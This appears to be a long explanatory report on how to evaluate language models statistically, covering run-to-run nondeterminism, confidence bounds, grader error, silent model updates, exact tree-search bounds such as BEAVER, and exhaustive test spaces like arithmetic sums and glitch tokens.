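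They tested the approach on two conventional classifiers, using each in turn to choose the sample for the other. They measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Across the two sets of transactions, the typical error in the estimated F1 was at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when they sampled legitimate transactions uniformly. But their conservative 95% confidence intervals still averaged 27 to 55 points wide.

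## Whether one run settles a prompt

All the test counts so far rest on the assumption that a prompt that passes once will always pass. Wu, Nair and Candès also assume this when they give each benchmark question one fixed result, right or wrong, although they cite evidence that results can vary between runs even at the most repeatable settings. If results do vary, running all 4,320 benefits prompts once cannot show that the assistant never fails, because a prompt it gets wrong a tenth of the time has a 90% chance of passing in a single run.

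### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At temperature zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the reply to a given prompt should be the same every time.

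In practice it often isn't, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies between runs. Servers save time by processing several users' requests in a batch, and the arithmetic routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy.

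The company sent Qwen3-235B, an open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding matters only when two tokens have almost the same score. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through a small Qwen model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two highest scores were closest. But a reply has many steps, and one changed token can alter everything after it. On school maths problems, 53.8% of replies differed at some point between the two conditions.

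Using more precise 32-bit numbers eliminated the changes in the test but roughly doubles the memory and computation. Batching also happens to make no difference at some text lengths. At 512 tokens, no batch size tested affected one model, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed its scores. An evaluator who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model is repeatable.

### How often the verdict changes

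Replies to the same prompt can differ without getting different grades. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), three Claude models at temperature zero produced between 3 and 21 distinct outputs in 50 runs of the same coding request. The differences were cosmetic, such as variable names, and the grade stayed the same.

Verdicts were less stable in a task closer to the benefits assistant's. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked models to label whether documents about a medical device met a requirement, using "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine". Suzuki tested seven commercial models through two services each, sending 70 prompts five times on each of two days. Ten of the 14 combinations of model and service changed the label on at least one prompt within the first day, and the least stable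 did so on 18 of the 70. Two more changed labels only between days. These prompts contained up to 500,000 characters of technical text, so the short benefits prompts may well vary less. Suzuki did not measure which labels were correct.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did check for correctness, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four similar questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

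If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them chosen at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

One wrong answer in six reduces this from 100% to 33%. The score for a family is the product of its four questions' chances.

For the best models, most of the drop to 86% comes from requiring four different questions at once. The top five models would answer 94% to 98% of individual questions correctly on all four tries, at most two percentage points below their single-try scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, would answer 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times. It nearly always gets a question right every time or wrong every time, so one run is almost always enough to tell which. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the least consistent model, the two figures are 84% and 53%.

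These results come from unusually troublesome questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Still, an evaluator can find out how repeatable a model's results are on a particular set of prompts by running a sample of them several times. Five identical results for one prompt are weak evidence, however, because by Suzuki's calculation they rule out only a chance above 45% that a run will give a different result.

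### What users can fix

Users of hosted models, which run on a provider's servers, have little control over this variation. In Suzuki's study, eight of the 14 combinations rejected the temperature setting, and Google's four accepted it but ignored it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) likewise left temperature unset for GPT-5-mini because that series does not let users control it. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control rounding.

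One model in Suzuki's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature zero and without reasoning before its answer. It still changed its label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, though on none through Amazon's. Reducing reasoning made labels less consistent for seven of the eight combinations that allowed it.

Organisations that run an open model on their own hardware can make its replies much more repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman became identical. In a speed test, an improved version of the routines took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the routines to SGLang, a program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the faster standard routines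 and checks their output against a repeatable calculation.

The slowdown from batch-invariant routines has since shrunk. Suzuki sent eight requests at a time to Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on a single graphics processor (GPU). With these routines, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time, and the run took 18% longer. Without them, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the label varied on five.

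This repeatability holds only for a fixed setup. When Suzuki moved a complete document-checking system to another type of GPU, 34 of 776 labels changed. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that outputs can also depend on how many GPUs the model is split across. An agency that hosts its own model can therefore settle a prompt with one run, but only if it serves the public with the same hardware and settings that it tested.

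### What it costs to repeat every prompt

If the agency uses a hosted model, each prompt has its own failure probability. No number of clean runs can show that this probability is zero, so the evaluator has to choose an acceptable limit. By the calculation behind the rule of three, it takes 299 clean runs of a prompt to show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%.

Repeating all 4,320 prompts 299 times takes 1,291,680 runs. At 1.6 cents each, that costs about $20,700, compared with $69 for running the list once. For agent runs at $1.98, it would cost about $2.6 million. If every run passes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that no prompt has a failure probability above 1%. (An evaluator who can read the model's token probabilities may be able to calculate a prompt's failure probability without so many runs.)

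Testing 4,320 prompts does not require a stricter standard for each one here, because a favourable verdict requires every prompt to pass. Jawad and colleagues needed a stricter standard because they were choosing among candidates. Suppose one prompt has a failure probability above 1%. The evaluator reaches the wrong verdict only if that prompt passes all 299 of its runs, which has a probability of less than 5%. The other prompts can only make a wrong verdict less likely. If two prompts have failure probabilities above 1%, the probability of a wrong verdict is below 0.25%.

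An evaluator who removes the prompts that failed and vouches for all the others would need to correct for the number of prompts tested, because if 100 prompts each fail slightly more than 1% of the time, about five will pass all 299 runs by luck.

Fewer runs still give useful information, especially about the average. If the failure probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the chance that every prompt passes once is

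(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N) ≤ e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The right-hand side falls to 5% when the probabilities add up to about 3. One clean run of the whole list therefore gives 95% confidence that the probabilities add up to less than 3, an average of less than 0.07% per prompt. This is the rule of three again, with N as the number of draws.

| Clean runs of each prompt | Total runs | Cost | Limit for any one prompt | Limit for the average |
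|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,320 | $69 | 95% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 21,600 | $346 | 45% | 0.014% |
| 59 | 254,880 | $4,100 | 5% | 0.0012% |
| 299 | 1,291,680 | $20,700 | 1% | 0.0002% |

Variation between runs thus undermines the main advantage of full enumeration, which is certainty about every prompt. It does little harm to Monte Carlo testing, because each draw is a new run of a randomly chosen prompt and the estimated failure rate already includes the variation.

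Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, which may be wrong if the evaluator does them all at once. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each of Suzuki's prompts the same label five times in one day through both of Google's services, but changed one or two labels by the next day. Spreading the runs over several days is safer.

### Repeating only some of the tasks

Evaluators who mainly want an average score can get a reliable margin of error from far fewer repeats. Cheng and colleagues study how to divide a fixed budget between covering more tasks and repeating some of them in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*. They first fix a grid of tasks and planned runs, along with the model version, settings and random seeds. They want to estimate the average score over the whole grid, which has 4,400 results for 880 coding tasks with five runs each.

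If every task gets the same result on all five runs, one run per task gives the exact score. But Cheng and colleagues prove that the evaluator cannot tell from those runs that the score is exact. Their proof compares two kinds of grid. In one, each task has a 40% chance of passing all five runs and otherwise fails all five. In the other, every task passes exactly two of its five runs. With one random run per task, the results from either grid have the same distribution as 880 tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time.

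Suppose 370 of the 880 runs pass. The true score is 42% on the first kind of grid and 40% on the second, and a valid interval has to allow for both. With 880 tasks, a valid 95% interval must therefore average at least about one percentage point wide on some grid where the estimate is exact.

Running some tasks twice helps distinguish the two cases, because the runs never disagree in the first case and often disagree in the second. If all runs of each task agree, quadrupling the number of tasks halves the width of the interval when each task is run once, but cuts it to about a quarter when a fixed share of the tasks is repeated. Cheng and colleagues prove that no valid method can shrink the interval faster in the worst case.

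They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, for 16 model configurations. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, their method took one result from each of the 880 tasks and a second result from a random 220 of them. The comparison method drew 1,100 results at random from the 4,400 recorded. Over 1,000 repetitions for each configuration, their method gave narrower 95% intervals on average for 15 of the 16 configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

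The results without repeats illustrate the theorem. With 880 outputs, one for each task, the estimate's typical squared error was 89% smaller than with random draws from the grid, but the interval was 56% wider.

The method works well when repeated runs usually agree. In the LiveCodeBench records, all five results agreed on 89.3% of the tasks for the median configuration. The method did worse in other settings, giving narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons where each run could contain two attempts by an agent, and in 27 of 528 where a run could contain up to 1,000 responses.

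The interval also describes the average over the planned runs, so it cannot rule out a rare failure. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the smaller number of runs as evidence that unobserved failures did not occur. If the agency planned five runs of each benefits prompt, it would have to do all 21,600 runs to be certain that none fails.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the assistant answers all 4,320 prompts correctly but the grader flags 1% of correct replies as failures. The evaluator will see about 43 false failures and has practically no chance of a clean result. For a perfect assistant to have a 95% chance of passing, the grader can flag no more than about one correct reply in 84,000. Repeating each prompt 299 times makes this worse, because a 1% false-alarm rate would then produce about 12,900 false failures.

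Staff can reread 43 replies in an afternoon and dismiss the false alarms. Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at them. If exactly one prompt fails and the grader misses a tenth of failures, full enumeration detects that failure only 90% of the time.

Running the prompt more times helps if the grader's misses are random. The 1% limit then requires 332 runs per prompt instead of 299. More runs don't help if the grader makes the same mistake each time. For instance, a program that searches for the word "qualify" might count "you would qualify if you were over 66" as a yes. A second grader that works differently can raise detection to 99% if its misses are unrelated to those of the first, but it will also give the evaluator more false alarms to check.

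Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade their questions and Claude Fable 5.2 to audit the answers marked wrong. The audit flagged about 3% of these as possibly correct, which is roughly 0.3% of all answers. At that rate, the benefits test would produce about 13 false failures. The audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it does not show how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

Grader error is easier to handle when estimating a rate. If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, the corrected failure rate is

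(observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

If the observed failure rate is 2%, with false alarms on 1% of correct replies and misses on 10% of failures, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or 1.1%. The correction becomes unreliable when real failures are much rarer than false alarms, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can then exceed the rate of real failures.

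### When the provider changes the model

Even a perfect test describes only the model the provider was serving at the time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave language models a startup's pitch and asked how much to invest, varying only the founder's name and university. Facchini tested a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later, using the same model name and identical prompts. The model favoured founders with French names in the first test but not the second. It favoured graduates of elite universities in both, though by about a fifth less in the second.

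The nine effects that Facchini measured, taken together, differed significantly between the two dates. No single effect changed significantly in the strictest statistical test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any particular change. A third measurement five weeks later did not differ detectably from the second.

The other three models from the 2025 test were no longer available by the same route. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. Facchini therefore describes an audit result as a claim, tied to a date, about something the provider controls.

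A fixed model name offers limited protection against changes to the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all offer versioned names, but none lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Replicate, a hosting company, does better by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents.

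Users can watch for changes themselves if the service reveals token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, each requesting a single token. At GPT-4.1 prices, the estimated cost is 14 cents a year per service. The checks suggested that undisclosed changes were widespread, although there was no independent record to confirm them.

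The agency could use such an alarm to decide when to rerun its list. It could also rerun all 4,320 prompts every week for about $3,600 a year, or every day for about $25,000. After 299 daily reruns without a failure, it would have the 1.29 million runs needed for the 1% limit. If the model had changed during that time, the limit would apply to each prompt's average failure probability over the period, not to its current one.

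For a form this small, a simpler solution is for the agency to run each prompt once, have staff check the replies, and show users the stored replies from then on. Variation between runs and changes to the model would no longer matter, and the agency would need new replies only when its own rules changed. But it would then be using the language model only to draft a table of 4,320 answers.

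## Enumerating a model's possible answers to one prompt

Running a prompt repeatedly is a slow way to reach a verdict on it, because each run produces only one of the model's possible replies. An evaluator who can read the model's next-token probabilities can calculate how likely each complete reply is and list the likely ones without sampling.

### The tree of possible answers

A forward pass is one run of the model over the text so far, and it gives the probability of every possible next token. A reply of 20 tokens takes about 20 forward passes.

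The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds one token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

A model's possible answers form a tree, in which each unfinished answer has one branch for every token in the model's vocabulary. With V tokens and answers of up to L tokens, the tree has about V^L leaves. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a vocabulary of 15 tokens allows 759,375 five-token answers. Current models have vocabularies of around 150,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁸³ possible 16-token answers.

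Nearly all of a model's possible answers to a prompt are gibberish with almost no probability. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, used 153 prompts to measure how concentrated the token probabilities are. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens together had more than 90% of the probability on average. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and groups the rest into a single end state. It then calculates the exact probability that the remaining tree produces a given kind of text, such as text that leans towards male terms.

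Even a trimmed tree can grow quickly. For five-token continuations of "The player won because", the tree had 94 states for Gemma-7B and about 260,000 for Mistral-7B. Building and checking the larger one took more than 13 hours. The exact result also applies only to the continuations that remain after trimming. At each step here, the tool kept tokens until their combined probability reached 80% or it had 15 of them. Five such steps may retain only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability, and less where 15 tokens fall short of 80%.

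### Expanding the most probable answer first

BEAVER, which Suresh and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, keeps track of the probability it has not explored. It starts with the empty answer, which has a probability of 1, and repeatedly takes the most probable answer it has not yet dealt with. If that answer is unfinished, BEAVER runs one forward pass and replaces it with all its one-token continuations. If it is finished, the grader marks it, and BEAVER adds its probability to the total for passes or the total for failures. At any point,

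total for failures ≤ failure probability ≤ 1 − total for passes

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the answers not yet processed. It can only shrink, and the bounds hold with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. BEAVER stops when no unprocessed answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes.

Suppose a benefits prompt describes someone who qualifies, and treat each word as one token. The first forward pass gives "Yes" 70%, "You" 20%, "No" 8% and everything else 2%. The search then continues as follows:

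| Forward pass | Unfinished answer expanded | Finished answer graded | Bounds on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty), 100% | none | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | "Yes", 70% | "Yes.", 66%, correct | 0% to 34% |
| 3 | "You", 20% | none | 0% to 34% |
| 4 | "You qualify", 15% | "You qualify.", 12%, correct | 0% to 22% |
| 5 | "No", 8% | "No.", 6%, wrong | 6% to 22% |
| 6 | "You don't", 5% | none | 6% to 22% |
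| 7 | "You don't qualify", 4.8% | "You don't qualify.", 4.5%, wrong | 10.5% to 22% |

With a tolerance of 5%, BEAVER stops after the fifth pass. The remaining 16% consists of beginnings such as "You don't" (5%), "Yes, but" (4%) and "You qualify if" (3%). With a tolerance of 4%, it runs two more passes and proves that the prompt fails more than 10% of the time.

Suresh and colleagues use that 10% line in their main experiments. They call a prompt risky if its failure probability is certainly above 10%, safe if it is certainly no higher, and open if the bounds leave both possible. (They state the bounds for the probability of an acceptable answer, which is one minus the failure probability.)

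Some graders can fail an answer before it ends. If a command must never delete files, an answer that begins with a delete command has already failed. BEAVER can then count every answer that starts the same way as a failure without exploring the rest. The 2025 version worked only with requirements of this kind. The revised version also accepts graders that need the complete answer, such as one that checks whether a reply states the right conclusion.

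### How many forward passes it needs

Suresh and colleagues prove that taking the most probable answer first, as BEAVER does, minimizes the number of forward passes needed to reach a given tolerance. This holds among all methods that start from the empty answer, expand one unfinished answer per forward pass and grade finished answers without a forward pass. The number of passes needed is exactly the number of unfinished answers with a probability above the tolerance.

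The proof works because adding a token can never make an answer more probable. If an unfinished answer has a probability above the tolerance, so does every shorter answer that leads to it. Any method must expand all unfinished answers above the tolerance to reach it, and BEAVER expands no others. In the benefits example, seven unfinished answers have a probability above 4%, so seven passes are necessary and sufficient.

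This also limits the number of model passes. Unfinished answers of the same length are mutually exclusive, so with a tolerance of 0.1%, fewer than 1,000 of them at any one length can have a probability above the tolerance. Answers of up to 32 tokens therefore need fewer than 32,000 passes, however large the vocabulary. The experiments averaged about 1,140 passes per prompt for computer code and 540 for toxic language, with a limit of 2,500.

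The theorem concerns the most probable answer left unexplored, not the gap between the bounds. Thousands of answers can each fall below the tolerance and still have a large total probability. This is especially a problem for refusals, because a model can decline a request in many ways. In one test with a reasoning model, 301 chains of reasoning ended with a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe for only one of them.

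### BEAVER against repeated sampling

Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws complete answers at random and uses their exact probabilities. The verifier adds an answer's probability to the total for passing or failing answers only the first time that answer appears. The resulting bounds are also certain, but the verifier often reruns the model on answers it has already seen and on openings that several answers share.

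The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 adversarial prompts per task. The privacy task checked whether the model revealed a real email address, the code task whether it wrote code with a known insecure pattern, and the toxicity task whether a classifier scored any part of the answer as toxic.

On toxicity, BEAVER certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling verifier did, with 4.4 times fewer forward passes. On code, it certified risk in 1.2 times as many prompts, with 1.5 times fewer passes. The two methods reached similar verdicts on privacy, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes. Email addresses are short, and a few had most of the probability, so the verifier kept drawing the same ones.

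For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, BEAVER certified 93 prompts as risky on toxicity, while the sampling verifier certified only four. On code, BEAVER certified 97 prompts as risky and the verifier 95, but BEAVER certified 57 as safe and the verifier 29. Certifying a prompt as risky requires finding answers graded as failures with a total probability of just over 10%, whereas certifying it as safe requires finding passing answers that total at least 90%, which usually takes much more searching.

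The comparison does not show that BEAVER is better than ordinary Monte Carlo testing. An evaluator who accepts 95% confidence needs only 29 runs without a failure to show that a prompt fails less than 10% of the time. At 32 tokens each, those runs take at most 928 forward passes, fewer than BEAVER used on the average code prompt. Monte Carlo testing could also give a verdict on many of the prompts that BEAVER left undecided. The sampling verifier is weaker than Monte Carlo testing because it counts only the probability of the answers it has seen. BEAVER is worth the extra work when the evaluator needs a bound with no sampling error, or when the answers are so predictable that a few passes cover nearly all of the probability.

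Samplers can also avoid repeats. Shi, Bieber and Sutton (2020), in *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models*, store the tree as they sample and subtract each drawn answer's probability from every branch that leads to it. In the benefits example, drawing "Yes." first removes 66% of the probability and leaves 34%. The next answer begins with "You" with probability 20/34, or 59%, instead of 20%. Because common answers can appear only once, the share of failures among the draws no longer estimates the failure probability. Shi and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the results.

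Suresh and colleagues tried a similar rule within BEAVER, choosing which unfinished answer to expand at random, in proportion to its probability. This rule needed 1.4 times as many passes as the standard rule on code and 2.2 to 2.4 times as many on toxicity, and the number of risky prompts changed by at most two.

### Lower bounds alone

Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree only for harmful answers. They choose which branches to expand by combining each branch's probability with a signal from the model's internal activity that tends to accompany harmful text. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if the signal is misleading. The method gives no useful upper bound, so it can never show that a prompt is safe.

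The tree search and ordinary sampling could each generate up to 1,000 tokens per prompt. Sampling usually found no harmful answers, so its exact binomial interval for the probability of a harmful answer had a lower limit of zero. The tree search nearly always proved a lower limit above zero, but that limit was never more than about 1.3 in a million.

A limit that small is weak evidence of how often the model causes harm. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so almost any answer is possible unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. For the same reason, no search of the tree can show that such a model never fails. The list of harmful answers is often more useful than the limit, because developers can use it in further training.

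When harmful answers are common enough to appear in a sample, sampling gives much tighter lower limits. In one appendix case, sampling gave a lower limit of 2.7% on the probability of harm, while the tree search gave 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Few evaluators would prefer the tree-search limit, even though it is certain and the sampling limit has a small chance of being too high.

Suresh and colleagues reimplemented the method and ran it on 50 code prompts and 50 toxicity prompts with two models. For each prompt, its budget was the number of forward passes BEAVER had used. The numbers certified as risky were:

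| Task and model | BEAVER | Nazeri and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 |
| Code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 |
| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 |

The reimplementation left 30 to 44 of every 50 prompts unresolved, compared with 3 to 21 for BEAVER. The test, which checked whether failures exceed 10%, suited BEAVER because Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

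A lower bound can be close to the true probability when the answers being counted are highly predictable. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measure how likely a model is to reproduce a memorised 50-token passage with at most five token edits. Changing just two tokens gives more than 10¹² variants, too many to list, so they keep only the 20 most probable partial answers at each step and add up the probabilities of the final answers within the five-edit limit. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this gave a lower bound of about 1%, which is 89% of an estimate from 10,000 random samples, and took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

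The method works at this length because memorised text has few likely continuations. For a 50-token answer to have a probability of 0.1%, its tokens must have an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87%. Reliable sampling of an answer with that 0.1% probability would take about 100,000 draws per passage. Cooper and colleagues can also calculate an upper bound by adding the probability of discarded answers that might still have matched, but they find it often loose.

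### Longer answers and other settings

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities after any partial answer. Evaluators can always get these from a model they run themselves, but often can't from a hosted one. In the main experiments, Suresh and colleagues also capped answers at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for code and toxicity, which is enough for an email address or the next line of a program but not for a page of advice.

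Many prompts stayed open even so. Lowering the tolerance settles some of them at a steep price, as the results for Qwen3-4B on the 300 code prompts show:

| Tolerance | Risky | Safe | Open | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 24 | 176 | 219 |
| 0.1% | 104 | 53 | 143 | 1,161 |
| 0.01% | 108 | 93 | 99 | 6,126 |

The main results are for temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The search is easier at lower temperatures. At temperature 0.7, with sampling limited to a few likely tokens, only nine code prompts remained unresolved, and the average fell to 305 passes. When the software always took the most likely token, none remained unresolved, and 85 prompts were risky, compared with 103 at temperature 1. Because the settings affect the results, an evaluator should use those of the deployed system.

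The bounds also take the grader's verdicts as given. In an earlier set of toxicity tests, raising the classifier's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201 out of 318. Rounding has a smaller effect. Two identical runs of BEAVER gave different verdicts on three to six of 300 prompts because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time.

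Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and nobody can list every possible chain. Suresh and colleagues drew 50 chains at random for each of ten prompts and searched the short answers that could follow each one. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. The bounds from each search are certain for that chain, but any conclusion about the whole prompt depends on which chains were drawn.

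### Exact bounds for random prompts

Evaluators can combine exact bounds on answers with random draws of prompts in the same way. For each task, Suresh and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a larger list and applied the exact binomial interval to the number that BEAVER certified as risky. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives a 95% interval of 13.8% to 22.8% for the share of the whole list that it would certify. For Llama-3.3-70B, it certified 279, and the interval was 89.5% to 95.6%.

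The true share of prompts that fail more than 10% of the time could be above these intervals, because some open prompts may also fail that often. Counting all 104 of Qwen3-4B's open toxicity prompts as risky gives 158 out of 300 and raises the upper limit to about 58%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true share is between 13.8% and about 58%. Most of that range comes from the open prompts, so drawing more prompts would not narrow it much.

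On privacy, the choice of prompts matters more. Qwen3-4B's average failure probability over the 300 prompts was certainly between 48.3% and 48.7%. When that average is used as an estimate for the whole list, the margin of error could be up to about six percentage points.

The evaluator can remove this sampling error by running every prompt on the list (10,000 for privacy, 4,096 for code and 5,000 for toxicity). At the average speeds Suresh and colleagues report, this would take about one hour for privacy and five to six hours each for code and toxicity, on one or two graphics processors. The open prompts would remain, and the lists are themselves random selections from a much larger set of possible wordings.

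The benefits form can produce only 4,320 prompts. If the agency hosts an open model whose replies are as predictable as the privacy answers, which took about 19 forward passes each, it can search all the prompts in about 82,000 passes. Running each prompt 299 times would take 1.29 million complete runs. The agency can then multiply each prompt's bounds by that prompt's share of requests and add the results. If the shares are right, the failure rate in use is certain to lie within the combined bounds.

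Showing that every prompt fails less than 1% of the time would take a stricter search, because the unexplored probability on the privacy task averaged between 0.4% and 4.3%, depending on the model. The agency can make this much easier by requiring each reply to begin with "Yes" or "No" and grading only that word. One forward pass per prompt then gives the probability of a wrong answer almost exactly.

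## AI test spaces that have been covered in full

The benefits form is a made-up example, but researchers have tested models on every input in several real test spaces, from sums of small numbers to every token a model can read. Most wanted a balanced average or a complete list of failures, and few were trying to prove that a model never fails. Readers can also use the published totals to calculate what a random sample of the same space would have shown.

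### Sums of two small numbers

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied how language models represent numbers internally when they add correctly. To find out which problems each model could solve, they tested it on every addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, using 10,000 prompts with one fixed wording. They took each model's most likely next token as its answer. Llama 3.1 8B got 37 sums wrong. Two older models, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B, got 1,585 and 2,282 wrong, respectively.

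A random sample of 100 distinct tests has a 69% chance of missing all 37 of Llama's errors, and a sample of 300 has a 32% chance. An evaluator needs about 780 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. After 300 correct answers, an evaluator could use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 1%, which is correct because the actual rate is 0.37%. But the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that Llama can add every pair of numbers below 100.

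Testing GPT-J on 20 random sums would reveal an error 97% of the time, so rejecting the model doesn't require running all 10,000. Kumar and colleagues ran them all because they needed to know which sums each model got right.

The multiplication results cover less of the space. They include only the 3,023 problems whose product is a single token for all three models, and every excluded problem has a product above 520. Llama's score of 96.8% on the included problems therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on two-digit multiplication as a whole.

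### A rule with 243 possible inputs

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models follow a stated rule when they judge other models' responses. In one test, the judge compares responses A and B on five criteria. For each criterion, the prompt states only whether A is better, B is better or they are equal, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible inputs. A response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In 180 of the 243 cases, each response is better on at least one criterion, and the judge must decline to name a winner.

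Pan and colleagues ran all 243 cases on three open models with reasoning turned on, using three sets of labels, both orders of the two responses and three random seeds. That makes 54 complete passes, or 13,122 judgements. The models named a forbidden winner twice and made no other mistakes.

Repeating the list exposed the problem. With only two mistakes, at least 52 of the 54 passes were clean, so a single pass would probably have missed both. Every prompt also ran three times on each model, so no prompt can have failed on all its runs.

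The failures were much more common with reasoning turned off. The judges chose the same forbidden winner in both response orders 376 times. That winner was always the response that was better on more criteria, although the rule bans majority voting.

### Every token in a vocabulary

A model's vocabulary is a finite list of tokens, so researchers can test every one. Some are glitch tokens, which the model handles wrongly. For example, one model has a single token for "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, but when asked about it, the model described a game about building forts.

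*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on every token in their vocabularies, asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The vocabularies had between 32,000 and 262,144 tokens, so the three tasks took about 5.5 million runs. A token failed if the model got any of the three tasks wrong. The share that failed ranged from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral-7B.

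A sample of 300 tokens would have been enough to estimate Qwen's failure fraction to within about four percentage points, but Tang and colleagues needed the full list of failing tokens to repair them. Their method replaces each failing token with other tokens that spell the same text. It fixed 25,770 of Qwen's 29,451 failing tokens.

The complete sweep also revealed the side effects of a simpler repair, which stops the software from forming the failing tokens. On Qwen, this repair fixed 41% of the failing tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, because the software builds some normal tokens out of failing ones. Normal tokens outnumber failing ones by more than seven to one, so the failure fraction rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. Testing 300 random tokens before and after the repair could not have reliably detected such a small rise. GlitchPatch leaves normal tokens unchanged by design, so it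 could not break any.

The earlier *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) looked for tokens that models had barely seen in training, and prompted the models only with likely candidates. It confirmed problems in 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The difference between that figure and the 12% to 20% in the full sweep doesn't show how many failures were missed by testing only those candidates, because Tang and colleagues also counted tokens that a model could repeat but not spell or measure.

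The table gives the chance that a random sample of distinct tests would have missed every failure in these spaces:

| Complete test | Size | Failures | Missed by 100 tests | Missed by 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions, Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 37 | 69% | 32% |
| Additions, GPT-J 6B | 10,000 | 1,585 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Judgements with reasoning | 13,122 | 2 | 98% | 95% |
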